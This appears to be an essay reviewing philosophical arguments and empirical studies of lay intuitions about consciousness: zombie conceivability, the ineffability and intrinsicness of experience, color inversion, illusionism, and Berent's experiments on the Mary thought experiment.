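Chalmers accepts that the word "zombie" makes a difference but considers this harmless. Philosophers define a zombie as lacking consciousness, so asking someone to imagine one is like asking them to imagine a "non-conscious duplicate". By his count, participants who read "zombie" got about five reminders that consciousness was missing, compared with one for those who read "duplicate". He adds that philosophers made the same argument for years using the terms "imitation man" or "absent qualia" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience), and that it seemed just as effective.

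In 1931 G. F. Stout described a zombie world without using the word "zombie". He imagined human bodies building bridges and arguing about materialism although nobody had ever had an experience, and he thought common sense would find this incredible. But he was arguing against philosophers who held that experiences have no effect on what bodies do, and people can conceive of things they find incredible.

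Chalmers's more serious objection is that both groups were asked the wrong question. He thinks one group in effect answered whether a non-conscious duplicate would be conscious, and the other answered whether a duplicate would be conscious.

This leaves out the sentence about darkness, which both groups read. But that sentence is also a problem, because participants who took it to mean "no experience" could deny that the copy has experience just by repeating what they had read, while the rest were judging an ordinary duplicate. In the same way, a reader can report that a character drew a square circle without being able to picture one. Fischer and Sytsma saw the risk of repetition and chose a metaphor so that people would have to think the story through.

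The small role of religion fits Chalmers's objection fairly well. Participants who were more involved in organized religion were slightly less likely to say that the copy has experiences (a correlation of −0.23), whichever word they read. Education and training in science or psychology made no difference. Fischer and Sytsma count religious belief as another source of zombie intuitions, but they predicted the link because they thought people who believe God provides souls would expect something built by scientists to lack experience. A believer who reasons this way is answering the last question in the table of judgments, which doesn't require imagining a zombie. The link is also so weak that religious belief can explain very little of the variation in answers.

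### What does "dark inside" mean?

Liu, in *All is Dark Inside*, accepts that the word "zombie" influences people, but points out that a philosopher can state the argument without it. It would be a real threat to the argument if most people couldn't conceive of a zombie, but Liu thinks the metaphor "all is dark inside" ruins the evidence for that claim. Nothing earlier in the story mentions experience, so participants couldn't know what was supposed to be dark. "Dark" can also mean sinister, gloomy or mysterious. Chalmers uses the phrase too, but only after saying outright that a zombie has no conscious experience. Liu suspects that many participants ignored the phrase and based their answers on the zombie's normal brain and behavior.

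The best evidence for this comes from Fischer and Sytsma's own preliminary work. They asked 213 people to imagine living beings in which "everything is dark inside", and on average people found it plausible that such beings are conscious. They suggest that people took the phrase to mean "full of bad thoughts and feelings". They point out that nothing in the story about the scientists supports this reading, since the scientists had copied an average person. But in the supplementary materials they suggest that people who read "duplicate" were likely to reinterpret the phrase this way, because it let them reconcile the darkness with a normal brain and normal behavior. If people don't take "dark inside" to mean "without experience", a story that relies on the phrase can't show that they are unable to imagine a lack of experience.

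Fischer and Sytsma also defend their result with figures from Peressini, who used literal wording and got even lower numbers. Only 8% of his undergraduates thought a medical procedure could remove their inner experience and leave their brain and behavior unchanged, and only 12% thought there could be a person physically and behaviorally identical to them with no inner experience. Liu replies that the students may have been thinking of what the laws of nature allow. Even if they weren't, Peressini had asked about possibility, and anyone who finds zombies conceivable but impossible would have said no. The failed pre-study also used literal wording, but its average participant leaned slightly towards calling the duplicates conceivable.

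Liu proposes telling people that there is something strange about the duplicate's mind, as if "the lights are on but nobody is home". This makes clear that the darkness concerns the mind, but people normally use the idiom for someone stupid or absent-minded. Liu expects readers to set that meaning aside because the duplicate behaves normally. If Fischer and Sytsma are right about salience bias, readers find this hard to do.

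### Bare duplicates and rich ones

Frankish, a physicalist, writes in *Zombies, duplicates, and theories of consciousness* that he would be glad to see the word "zombie" disappear from the debate. But he doubts the study shows that people lack the dualist intuition behind the argument, because "duplicate" may also be a loaded word. To imagine a zombie, people have to imagine what he calls a bare duplicate, which has all the original's physical properties and nothing else. Many may instead imagine a rich duplicate, which also has whatever normally comes with those properties. He compares imagining a zombie to imagining a duplicate of fire that doesn't burn.

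Suppose a woman thinks that brains produce experience the way fires produce smoke. She is a dualist, because she thinks experience is something distinct from the brain. If she is told that scientists have copied her brain, she will expect the copy to produce experience too, so she will say that the duplicate is conscious. Fischer and Sytsma would count her among the people who can't conceive of a zombie, although she might find it easy to imagine a brain that had stopped producing experience. Frankish reports, from conversation and not from data, that lay people often think physicalism means that the mind depends on the brain, a view she could accept.

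In *The Conceivability Wars*, Cortesi discusses the zombie's opposite, "shombies", which are physical duplicates of us that have conscious experience. Some opponents of dualism argue that a purely physical creature of this kind is just as conceivable as a zombie, and that if whatever is conceivable is possible, dualism must be false. The result is a stalemate. This matters for the experiment because one person may be able to imagine both creatures. Someone who says that a duplicate would be conscious has described the first one that came to mind and may also be able to imagine a zombie.

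None of the objections undermines the finding that people are readier to deny experience to a "zombie" than to a "duplicate". The finding comes from a single experiment, but a researcher who wants to know how common the intuition is should clearly avoid the word "zombie". The claim that most people can't conceive of a zombie has much weaker support, because the experiment doesn't show whether the share who can is one in five, one in two or higher.

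Fischer and Sytsma also argue that the hard problem comes from philosophers' arguments and not from common sense. They cite unpublished figures from Gottlieb and Lombrozo's study, in which only 7% of participants disagreed that science could one day fully explain having headaches. The published averages couldn't show how few people in that sample firmly rejected a scientific explanation of a simple experience. But refuting the zombie argument wouldn't remove the gap for everyone who feels it. Levine regards the conceivability of zombies as the main sign of the gap, yet he thinks the gap would remain even if zombies were impossible.

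### What philosophers say

Professional philosophers have answered a direct question about zombies in two surveys. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) reports the first PhilPapers survey, which 931 philosophers from 99 leading departments completed in 2009. The 2020 survey covered many more departments and countries, and about 1,600 philosophers answered its question about zombies.

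| Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Inconceivable | 16.0% | 16.4% |
| Conceivable but not metaphysically possible | 35.6% | 36.5% |
| Metaphysically possible | 23.3% | 24.4% |
| Other | 25.1% | 22.5% |

The columns aren't quite comparable, because "other" includes people who skipped the question or didn't know enough about it in 2009, but not in 2020. Among those who chose one of the three main answers, about 79% in each year accepted that zombies are conceivable. Around three in five of those who accepted this denied that zombies are possible, so they accepted step 1 of the argument but rejected step 2.

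If step 4 is right, anyone who believes that zombies are possible should be a non-physicalist, but in 2009 the correlation between the two views was only about 0.25. Specialists in the philosophy of mind were somewhat less likely than other philosophers to say that zombies are possible.

The 79% isn't directly comparable with the 16 to 22% of lay people who denied experience to the "duplicate", because the philosophers said whether zombies are conceivable, while the lay participants said what a copy would be like. Many of the philosophers had also known the argument for years, and some had presumably accepted that zombies are conceivable because of it. Philosophers may have talked themselves into the intuition, but the difference between the figures can't establish that.

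Fischer and Sytsma suspect that salience bias affects philosophers too, since the survey question used the word "zombies". In unpublished work, Fischer and other colleagues found that other words had similar effects on professional philosophers. To test this, the next survey could give half the philosophers the usual question and the other half the same question about "physical duplicates without consciousness". If Chalmers is right, the answers should hardly differ. If many fewer philosophers found the duplicates conceivable, film zombies would have influenced philosophers' judgments.

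### A better test

Fischer and Sytsma list three requirements for future experiments, and they return to the design problem in their symposium reply. The story must avoid words with a distracting common meaning. It must get people to imagine a creature that really lacks experience. And people must combine everything they have read instead of repeating one sentence. The last two requirements conflict, because the most reliable way to convey that the creature lacks experience is to state it, and people can then just repeat that statement.

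Control stories would reduce the conflict. Participants could read plainly worded stories about three duplicates: a physical copy of a person that has no experiences, a physical copy of cyanide that isn't poisonous because the laws of nature are different, and an exact copy of a box that is an inch taller than the original. They would say whether each story makes sense or contradicts itself. Anyone who accepts the box story is going along with whatever they read, and anyone who rejects the cyanide story is probably thinking about what could happen in our world. If someone accepts the cyanide story and rejects the box story, their answer about the person would be good evidence of whether they can conceive of a zombie.

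The same participants should also say whether such a creature is possible and whether a real duplicate of them would have experiences, since the answers to the three questions can differ. Researchers should check that participants understood that the creature has no experiences. Fischer and Sytsma checked only what participants had understood about the brain and the behavior, so nobody knows how many of the 188 understood this. Asking people to explain their answers in their own words would help, because an answer like "it would be very depressed" shows that the participant has not conceived of a zombie.

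The researchers could also ask about color inversion, or about a copy that pulls its hand from a flame and yells but feels no pain. Neither case requires a general idea of experience, so people who can imagine these cases but not a zombie may lack that idea rather than the ability to conceive. The psychologist Iris Berent has also run experiments about zombies, though mainly to find out what produces people's intuitions about consciousness.

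## Does experience seem indescribable, and does it seem intrinsic?

Many philosophers would say that a zombie lacks qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the taste of milk or the appearance of a glass of milk at sunset. According to Dennett's *Quining Qualia* (1988), qualia are traditionally supposed to be ineffable (nobody can put them into words), intrinsic, private (nobody else can check them) and directly apprehended by the person who has them. Dennett accepts that people have conscious experiences but denies that the properties of those experiences are special in any of these ways.

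According to this tradition, qualia are ineffable partly because they are intrinsic. An intrinsic quality is supposed to be simple, so it would have no parts to describe. This explanation could be wrong. Outside the mind, a thing can easily be ineffable without being intrinsic, or the reverse.

| | Easy to describe | Hard to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Being a cube | The exact shape of a torn edge |
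| Relational | Being someone's aunt | The way a girl resembles her grandfather |

A cube's shape is intrinsic, since it would still be a cube if nothing else existed, yet we can describe that shape in one word. A girl's resemblance to her grandfather isn't intrinsic, because it depends on both their faces, and relatives who notice it immediately may still be unable to describe it.

The quality of an experience could be both relational and hard to describe. *Quality space computations for consciousness* (Fleming and Shea, 2024) discusses the hypothesis that people experience each sensory state in relation to other possible ones. On a strong version of this view, red looks the way it does because of its place among the other colors, closer to orange than to blue. Someone could accept this and still be unable to convey how red looks, because there are too many relations to list.

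### What "I can't describe it" can mean

A person who says that the taste of coffee is indescribable might mean any of four things.

| Meaning | What would prove the person wrong |
|---|---|
| I don't know the words | A course in coffee tasting |
| My language doesn't have the words | A word from another language, or a new one |
| There is too much detail to put into words | A long enough description |
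| No description could convey what it is like | A description that told someone who had never tasted coffee what it is like |

Levinson and Majid (2014), in *Differential Ineffability and the Senses*, call a sensation weakly ineffable if a particular language can't express it, and strongly ineffable if no language can. For example, Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, has no word for blue. Its speakers might say that something looks like the shallow sea over sand, but a listener couldn't be sure which blue they meant, or even that they meant a color. Blue is therefore weakly ineffable in Yélî Dnye, though not in English. Philosophers such as John Searle deny that anything is strongly ineffable, because speakers can always add to their language.

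A new word doesn't necessarily help the listener, though. Levinson and Majid count a sensation as codable if a language has an expression that is true exactly when the sensation occurs. "This looks red to me" passes that test, but it doesn't tell someone blind from birth how red looks. The last row of the table contains the ineffability intuition that interests philosophers. The first three rows contain complaints about vocabulary or time, which people can also make about things other than experience.

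### How much do words leave out?

The best-developed explanation of ineffability starts from the third row. Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, propose that an experience is rich if it contains a lot of information, and ineffable to the extent that a report loses that information. They measure both in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If X is the experience and Y is the report, the loss is

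H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y)

Here H(X) is the information in the experience, I(X;Y) is the information the report conveys about it, and H(X|Y) is what the listener still doesn't know.

Suppose a screen shows one of eight equally likely shades, four of them red and four blue. Identifying the shade takes three yes-or-no questions, so H(X) is 3 bits. A viewer who says only "red" or "blue" answers one of these questions, so I(X;Y) is 1 bit. The listener still has four shades to choose from, so the loss is 2 bits.

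The loss is greater with a real screen, which mixes 256 levels each of red, green and blue, giving about 16.8 million settings, or 24 bits. One word chosen from eleven color words can convey at most about 3.5 bits, so it loses at least 20.5 bits if all the settings are equally likely. People can't tell all these settings apart, so the loss from their experience is smaller, but one word still leaves out most of the detail.

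Ji and colleagues think that the brain loses information in stages, even before anyone speaks:

1. The senses supply far more detail than a person can keep in mind.
2. Activity in working memory, which holds information for a few seconds, settles into one of a limited number of stable patterns, called attractors. Many different starting states lead to the same pattern, just as rain that falls anywhere in a valley ends up in the same river. The pattern therefore doesn't reveal exactly where the activity started.
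3. The person puts the stable pattern into words, which lose still more. "I saw a fat cat" leaves out the cat's color, its pose and the room it was in.

Information loss can't explain the intuition by itself. A camera loses information when it compresses a photograph, but it has no intuition that anything is missing. Ji and colleagues suggest that a stable pattern may include an estimate of how many different states could have led to it, which would let people notice the loss. They apply this idea to a 1960 experiment in which George Sperling showed people a grid of letters for a fraction of a second. Participants could name the letters in whichever row he asked about, usually about four, but not those in the other rows, yet they said they had seen more. On this interpretation, participants had kept a summary of the grid and a sense of how much it left out.

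This explanation is topic-neutral because it refers to stored information and not to consciousness. But Ji and colleagues don't show that the brain makes such an estimate.

### When nothing is lost

Web designers can specify any of the 16.8 million screen colors exactly with a six-character code. Sending the code to a colleague loses no information about the color, so the conditional entropy H(X|Y) is zero. But a colleague blind from birth couldn't learn from the code how the color looks. A sighted colleague may also feel that the code leaves out the look of the color, even if she can reproduce it perfectly. So a description can be complete by this measure and still seem to miss the quality of the experience.

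Ji and colleagues measure communication between people differently, by the length of the shortest computer program that could reconstruct the speaker's experience from the speaker's words, given how the listener's brain works. They prove that the average length has an upper limit, which rises with the difference between the two brains. This would help explain why Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, learns so little from other people's descriptions of red. She knows how a brain responds to red, but her own brain has never responded that way.

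The proof shows less about Mary than it may seem to. It limits how much a listener needs beyond the words. This limit is low when two brains are similar and high when they are very different, but a high limit doesn't guarantee that the listener needs much more. The model also treats an experience as a list of numbers, so every experience is describable in principle, as Ji and colleagues say. Anyone with the stronger intuition will reply that the numbers leave out what the experience is like. So the model explains well why experience is hard to describe, but it explains the stronger intuition only if people mistake a very difficult description for an impossible one.

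Dennett gives the example of two spies who tear a Jell-O box in half so that they can recognize each other later. The torn edge is so complicated that the only practical way to describe its shape is to hold up the other half. He thinks people are in a similar position with tastes and sounds. After hearing an osprey's cry, they can recognize it again, but they can describe it only as the sound they heard. A field guide's description ("sounds annoyed") rules out many birds but doesn't single out the cry. Dennett calls such properties "practically ineffable" and sees no reason to think that any are ineffable in principle.

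*Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) traces the hard problem to lost information. The optic nerve carries tens of millions of bits per second, but people can consciously report at most a few hundred. According to the paper, people want others to understand their experiences, and the discomfort of not being able to describe those experiences fully makes them puzzled about consciousness.

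But people lose information whenever they describe anything complicated. Nobody could describe the position of every stone in a gravel driveway, but people don't conclude from this that physics leaves something out. They might treat experience differently because they want others to understand their toothaches and don't care whether others know about the gravel. If so, people who care more about sharing their feelings should find consciousness more puzzling. Díaz asked about something similar, "inward thinking", and people's answers didn't predict their problem intuitions. This is weak evidence against the proposal, because he designed the questions to measure something else.

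### Too rich or too simple?

The philosopher Zoltan Jakab gives nearly the opposite explanation of ineffability. According to Metzinger and Walde's *Commentary on Jakab's Ineffability of Qualia*, he thinks experiences such as pure red are ineffable because they have too little structure. A listener can follow the instruction "Imagine a blue triangle" by putting the parts together, because they already have a word for each part. Similarly, a speaker can describe orange as a mixture of red and yellow, but pure red has no such parts.

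If experience is hard to describe because it is rich, a crowded street should be the hardest thing to describe, and a patch of pure red should be fairly easy. If the reason is simplicity, the red should be hardest. Both explanations could be partly right, since people can convey the layout of a street but not all its details, while with red they hardly know where to begin. Ji and colleagues don't accept that red is simple, however, because they count the things people associate with it, such as warmth and aggression, as part of the experience.

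Metzinger and Walde object that finding parts in the experience of red wouldn't make it describable. If it turned out to be a mixture of two simpler experiences, a speaker could describe the mixture but would still have to convey what each of the two is like. The same problem would arise however many times the parts were divided. If they are right, the simplicity of red doesn't explain why it is ineffable.

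They also cite Diana Raffman's point that people can tell apart many more shades than they can recognize later. Someone comparing two similar reds side by side sees the difference, but can't say the next day which one is on the wall. The only shades people can reliably recognize are pure red, yellow, green and blue. This helps explain why people lack words for most shades, because they can't use a word consistently for a shade they don't recognize. It can't explain why pure red seems indescribable, since people recognize it easily and have a word for it.

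With practice, an experience can also stop seeming simple. Dennett asks readers to pluck the lowest string of a guitar and listen to the note, which many people hear as a single sound they can't describe. They then pluck the string while touching it lightly at its midpoint, which produces a purer note an octave higher. When they pluck the open string again, they can hear the higher note within the original sound. The string vibrates as it did the first time, but they can now describe two parts of the sound. Wine tasters and musicians learn to describe more of what they taste and hear in the same way. These cases show that people can be wrong when they think they will never be able to describe an experience, but they don't show that a description could replace hearing the note.

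### Colors, tastes and smells in twenty languages

English speakers name colors easily and struggle with smells. In *The differential coding of perception in the world's languages*, Majid, Roberts and colleagues (2018) tested whether people everywhere have the same difficulty. They presented colors, shapes, sounds, textures, tastes and smells to 313 speakers of 20 languages and collected 44,091 descriptions. Three of the languages were sign languages, and they left out the sounds for deaf signers.

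For each item, they calculated the chance that two randomly chosen descriptions in the same language would match. If six of ten people call a smell "smoky" and four call it "burnt", the score is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or 0.47. A score of 1 means everyone used the same description, and 0 means no two people did.

Western writers since Aristotle have usually ranked sight first and hearing second, with touch, taste and smell below them. English came closest to this order, but the 20 languages produced 13 different rankings. Malay speakers agreed most about shapes and least about smells, while speakers of Umpila, an Australian language, did the reverse. On average, agreement was highest for colors and tastes and lowest for smells, so the order is not completely arbitrary.

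How easily people can describe smells seems to depend partly on culture. *Inter- and Intra-Species Communication of Emotion* cites research comparing two communities on the Malay Peninsula, in which the mobile hunter-gatherers named odors much more easily than their more settled neighbors. English speakers may therefore call smells indescribable because of their language, or because they pay little attention to smells.

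This is strong evidence about weak ineffability, but it doesn't show whether people think no words could convey a smell. The score measures how much speakers agree, not how much their words convey. If every speaker described every smell as "strong", each smell would score a perfect 1, but the word wouldn't distinguish one smell from another. Levinson and Majid also point out that many smell descriptions name a source. A listener who hears "It smells like a rose" learns what to sniff, but the description helps only someone who already knows how roses smell.

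People can also know a smell without having a name for it. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* reports that children could name only 15% of hazardous smells but correctly identify 79% of them. Even when people have a name for a smell, they may feel that it leaves something out. *The intentionality of smell* makes this point about the Jahai, hunter-gatherers in Malaysia who name odors as easily as colors. A person may fully name and classify a smell but still be unable to say what the experience is like in itself. The paper gives no evidence that Jahai speakers react this way, but asking them would help test whether the ineffability intuition comes from a lack of words. If it does, they should have it less often about smells than English speakers do.

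### Can your red be my green?

The most familiar argument that experience is intrinsic comes from color inversion, which John Locke discussed in 1690. Suppose Ann and Ben learned their color words from the same objects. Both call tomatoes red and grass green, and both stop at red lights. But tomatoes look to Ben the way grass looks to Ann, and grass looks to him the way tomatoes look to her. Ben's experience of a tomato has the same typical causes as Ann's and the same effects on what he says and does, so philosophers say the two experiences have the same functional role. Only their quality differs, so if the story is coherent, the quality can't consist in the functional role.

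Someone who finds the story coherent has most of the intrinsicness intuition. The rest of the intuition concerns relations between experiences. Ben's colors have to be rearranged so that he still judges orange to be closer to red than to blue, and this may not be possible for every color. Levinson and Majid describe the space of perceived colors as a distorted sphere. A distorted shape doesn't usually match itself when flipped, so a complete swap would probably change which colors Ben judges to be similar. If the quality of red consists in its place among the other colors, it couldn't be completely swapped without anyone noticing.

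The inversion story is compatible with the belief that experience is physical. Perhaps the quality of red is an intrinsic property of some kind of brain activity, and Ben's brain uses a different kind in the same role. Someone who believes this has the intrinsicness intuition but can still think zombies are inconceivable, because a duplicate of Ben would have the same brain activity and so the same qualities.

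People can also wonder about inversion without having the intrinsicness intuition. Dennett says that when he wonders whether someone else's blue is his blue, he may only be wondering whether they would sort shades the same way he does and confuse the same ones under various conditions, which ordinary tests could answer. A survey whose only question was "Could your red be my green?" would therefore count some people as having the intuition even though they think of color entirely in terms of what people can tell apart.

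Dennett's objection to inversion begins with a person who wakes up to find that the grass looks red and the sky yellow. Surgeons could have caused this in two ways. They might have switched the signals early in the visual system, which on the traditional view changes the person's qualia. Or they might have left those signals alone and switched the memory links used to compare today's colors with yesterday's, which changes only the person's reactions. The person would notice and report the same difference either way, so they couldn't tell from their own experience which operation they had undergone.

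This is a good argument against combining two items on Dennett's list. If qualia are intrinsic, it seems that people can't always directly apprehend whether their own have changed. But a defender of intrinsic qualities can admit that memory is unreliable. She may be certain how the grass looks now but wrong about how it looked yesterday.

### In the tomato, the ankle or the mind?

The story about Ann and Ben treats color as belonging to a person's experience. In *Phenomenological Obviousness and the New Science of Consciousness*, Sytsma calls the opposite idea the "naive view": the red a person sees belongs to the tomato. He thinks that most people hold this view, and that philosophers and scientists have learned to distinguish this physical red from a second red that exists only in experience.

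He supports this with lay answers about the robot that sees red. If people recognized two meanings of "see red" and chose between them, their answers should have formed two clusters, one for yes and one for no, but they didn't. The argument is reasonable but indirect, because people who noticed both meanings might have chosen a number in the middle, and nobody asked participants where the red was. The answers about injured soldiers are better evidence that people place pains in the body, since a soldier can have a pain he doesn't feel if the pain is in the wound.

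People may also think differently about different senses. Levinson and Majid observe that people can often settle a disagreement about an object's color by checking the object, but not a disagreement about a taste or smell. The same perfume can smell good to one person and bad to another without either being wrong. This is an observation about how people argue, not an experimental result, but it suggests that people may treat color as part of the object and smell as partly dependent on who is smelling it.

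If Sytsma is right about color, people can find the inversion story coherent but understand it differently from philosophers. They may think that either Ann or Ben is seeing the tomato wrongly, whereas a philosopher who thinks of colors as qualities of experience would usually say that neither is. Asking people which of the two sees the tomato's real color would help separate these interpretations.

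People who hold the naive view may still think that color is intrinsic to the tomato. Dennett imagines explaining intrinsic properties to a beginner using a ball that belongs to Tom, has spent a week in the closet and is red. Many people would say that only its redness is intrinsic.

### Why would experience seem intrinsic?

Dennett points out that the redness of the ball is relational, because it depends on how the ball affects people who look at it. Bitterness is a clearer example because the chemical phenol-thio-urea tastes bitter to some people and is tasteless to others. Dennett suggests that when people learn this, they still assume an intrinsic quality but move it from the object into the mind. He sees no need for this step. Similarly, a banknote is worth ten dollars because people will accept it for ten dollars' worth of goods, and explaining this doesn't require an intrinsic value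 somewhere else.

If the intuition about experience arises this way, it should be more common among people who have studied the science or philosophy of perception. Someone who has never doubted that tomatoes themselves are red has no reason to attribute the redness to experience instead.

Frankish (2016) gives a different explanation in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*. In his account, when people pay attention to their experience, they are aware of brain states with complicated chemical properties, contents, and effects on emotion and motivation. Introspection, the ability to notice one's own mental states, doesn't represent all this detail but combines it into what seems to be a "simple, intrinsic phenomenal feel". He compares this to a conjuring trick, which works because the audience misses most of what the magician does.

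Frankish expects the appearance to persist even after people change their minds about it, as optical illusions do, and suggests that it may be built into human psychology. If so, the intuition should be about as common among people who have never studied perception as among those who have. This prediction is the clearest difference between his explanation and Dennett's story about relocated colors, and comparing people with different educations would be a fair test of it.

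Frankish's explanation needs another step, because people can fail to notice a relation without judging that there is none. The headless woman illusion, a stage trick mentioned by Chalmers, shows how that step might work. A black cloth hides a performer's head against a black background, and the audience, not seeing her head, seems to see a woman without one. David Armstrong used the trick to explain why the mind seems non-physical. Similarly, people who don't notice how a pain depends on its causes and effects may conclude that it doesn't depend on them.

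People don't always make this mistake. A banknote's appearance doesn't show that its value depends on other people, but adults know it does because they have seen money change hands and can imagine a shop refusing it. Experience may be different because people can't examine it in the same way. Derk Pereboom, whom Frankish discusses, notes that we can check what we see by moving or using an instrument, but we can't check introspection by looking at an experience from another angle.

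People also rarely notice how much color experience depends on its surroundings. Metzinger and Walde describe experiments in which a single color fills a person's entire field of vision. Within three to six minutes, the color typically fades to something like gray fog, and in one study 5 of 16 observers reported that they stopped seeing altogether. So a person can't keep seeing red with nothing to compare it to. But this doesn't prove that the quality of red is relational. A wooden cube needs a carpenter to make it, but its shape is still intrinsic. Likewise, red may need a background to appear and still have an intrinsic quality.

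Frankish's explanation can also account for people who think colors are in tomatoes and pains are in ankles. He describes an "outward-looking" version of illusionism, in which experience presents these qualities as belonging to objects and parts of the body, so the mistake is about those things rather than the mind.

A realist about consciousness can accept that introspection makes experience seem intrinsic when it isn't. Frankish calls this weak illusionism, which accepts that felt qualities exist and denies only that they have features such as being ineffable or intrinsic. His own view, strong illusionism, denies that felt qualities exist. He doubts that the weak form is stable, because he can't see what would be left of a felt quality without those features.

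### Testing both intuitions in the same people

There seems to be no direct test of either intuition. Levinson and Majid wrote in 2014 that ineffability had received "hardly any empirical work". The later study of 20 languages measured how people name sensations, and surveys about robots and pain measured when people attribute experiences and where they locate them. None of them measured whether people think words could convey an experience, or whether people think an experience could keep its quality if its causes and effects changed.

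A direct test could start with an unfamiliar smell, so that participants have no ready-made description. For each question about the smell, they would also answer a similar one about something that isn't an experience.

| Question about the smell | Comparison | Answers that suggest the intuition |
|---|---|---|
| Could any description, however long, tell someone who has never smelled this what it is like? | Could any description, however long, tell someone who has never seen this torn edge exactly what shape it is? | No for the smell, yes for the edge |
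| Could it smell exactly the same to you if something else caused it and you reacted to it differently? | Could this banknote be worth the same if nobody would accept it? Could this block still be a cube if nobody could see or use it? | Yes for the smell and the cube, no for the banknote |

The comparisons would show whether people understood the questions. Someone who says that no description could convey the torn edge is probably thinking about how long a full description would take. Someone who thinks the banknote would keep its value either has an unusual view of money or isn't distinguishing intrinsic properties from relational ones. Participants should also say whether they have the words for the smell, and whether they think it belongs to the substance or to their own experience.

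Half of them would then spend a few weeks learning to pick out and name the parts of smells, as wine tasters do, and everyone would answer again. The training should make people less likely to say they lack the words. If they also became more willing to say that a description could convey the smell to someone who had never smelled it, the stronger intuition would depend at least partly on vocabulary. If they still said that no description could, a lack of words would be a poor explanation of that intuition.

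The test in the second row of the table would examine the traditional link between the two intuitions. If smells seem intrinsic because they seem simple, people trained to pick out their parts should become less sure that a smell could stay the same when its causes and effects change. If the training changed their opinion about whether smells can be described but left them just as sure of this, that would be a dissociation between the ineffability and intrinsicness intuitions.

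## Do the intuitions share a cause?

If a course in describing smells changed one intuition about experience but not another, the two would probably have different causes. Papineau expects one conviction to underlie all the puzzlement, namely that the mind is distinct from the brain. The psychologist Iris Berent also proposes a common origin, but traces the puzzlement to two biases that sometimes conflict.

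One conviction could plausibly produce three of the five intuitions. Someone who already thinks of mind and body as two things may expect the mind to outlast the body, wonder how a brain produces experience, and imagine a body that works normally without experience. It's less clear why the same conviction would make the taste of coffee seem indescribable, or make the way a pain feels seem independent of its causes.

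Papineau disputes the common view among philosophers that consciousness is puzzling because nobody could work out facts about experience from physical facts alone. He argues that many other facts also seem impossible to derive from physics, yet they don't perplex people in the same way. Philosophers can't even agree on whether experience is a special case, so he doubts that ordinary people are reacting to anything so abstract. He thinks they start out as dualists and are puzzled as a result, a view Levine had also adopted by 2004. But Papineau allows that several causes may work together to produce the puzzlement, and he has listed as many as six, so even on his view a single conviction may have several causes.

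### What each hypothesis predicts

If the five intuitions share a cause, people who have one of them strongly should tend to have the others. Anything that weakens the cause should weaken all five, and children should acquire them at about the same age. If each has its own cause, researchers should be able to change one without changing the others, and the intuitions should appear at different ages and in different people. Some separate causes have already been proposed. For example, the word "zombie" reminds readers of film monsters, and reports of experience lose information, but neither fact should make anyone expect people to survive death.

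Correlations alone can't establish which hypothesis is right. A religious upbringing could instill several of the intuitions separately, and a cause that affects everyone equally wouldn't show up in correlations. Díaz's single factor is little help because all his statements were about one pain in one brain region.

Changing a suspected cause is a better test, provided that the researchers measure more than one intuition afterwards. Most experiments have measured only one.

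### What did Mary know?

Berent tested her account on the story of Mary, which the philosopher Frank Jackson introduced in 1982. Mary knows every physical fact about color vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. One day she leaves the room and sees a red rose. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *There's Something About Mary* sets out Jackson's argument roughly as follows:

1. Before she leaves, Mary knows every physical truth.
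2. She doesn't know every truth, because she learns one when she leaves.
3. So at least one truth is not physical.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* identifies three claims in the intuition behind this argument: Mary knows every physical fact, she learns something when she leaves the room, and she couldn't have deduced it from what she already knew. People can accept the second claim without the others. For example, they may doubt that any scientist could know every physical fact, and assume that seeing the rose teaches Mary one she had missed.

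In *Who knows what Mary knew?*, Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner (2022) asked members of the US public about a version of the Mary story, and 82.1% thought she doesn't know what it is like to see red until she sees it. This answer was common across demographic groups. Chalmers had predicted that intuitions about Mary would be particularly robust, and this intuition is clearly more popular than the view that a physical duplicate would lack experience.

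But people can give this answer without believing in a gap, and many materialists would give it too. Someone may think that a person has to see red to know what it is like, much as a person has to get into the water to learn to swim, without thinking that a complete science of vision would leave anything unexplained. The result is closer to the ineffability intuition, since Mary has read every description there is and still doesn't know what red looks like.

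### Two biases

Berent's explanation of the reaction to Mary, in *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, combines intuitive dualism with essentialism. Essentialism is the belief that a living thing has a hidden, inborn essence that makes it what it is. A raccoon painted to look like a skunk is still a raccoon, because the paint doesn't change its essence. Berent argues that people locate this essence in the body, and that their reasoning about Mary goes like this:

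1. A change transforms someone only if it affects their essence.
2. The essence is in the body.
3. Seeing seems bodily, because people see with their eyes. Seeing red for the first time can therefore transform Mary.
4. Knowledge doesn't seem to be anywhere in the body, so gaining more of it can't transform her.

On this account, the rose matters to Mary because seeing it seems more physical than knowing about it. Berent contrasts this with what she calls the ontological account, on which Mary's experience seems special because people can tell it isn't physical.

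To compare the two accounts, she asked people how transformative an event would be and how likely it was to "show up" in a brain scan. They answered on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "cannot tell". In the table, "unclear" means the average was not reliably different from 4.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Events compared | Transformative? | In the brain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | Mary sees red; a billiards expert learns physics | Mary yes, expert no | Mary yes, expert unclear |
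| 2 | 57 | Mary sees red; a painter of roses learns the science of color | Mary yes, painter unclear | Mary yes, painter unclear |
| 3 | 29 | Mary sees a rose; a rose flashes too briefly for her to notice | Seen yes, flashed unclear | Seen yes, flashed unclear |
| 4 | 56 | The same as in 3 | Seen yes, flashed no | Seen yes, flashed unclear |
| 5 | 28 | The same as in 1, plus two matching AI systems | Mary yes, others unclear | Not asked |

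People who thought that consciously seeing red would transform Mary more also tended to think the experience was more likely to show up in her brain. The correlation was 0.36 in the first experiment, just short of statistical significance, and 0.48, 0.51 and 0.63 in the next three. Berent had expected that if Mary's experience seemed special because it seemed non-physical, the correlation would be negative or absent.

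Participants read that after a picture of a rose was flashed, Mary would report seeing nothing but would recognize the word "rose" more quickly, so the picture must have registered somewhere. They were still unsure whether it would show up in her brain, but were much more confident that a rose she consciously saw would. They apparently expect consciousness to affect the brain, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always think of consciousness as separate from the body.

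### Do these ratings measure the gap?

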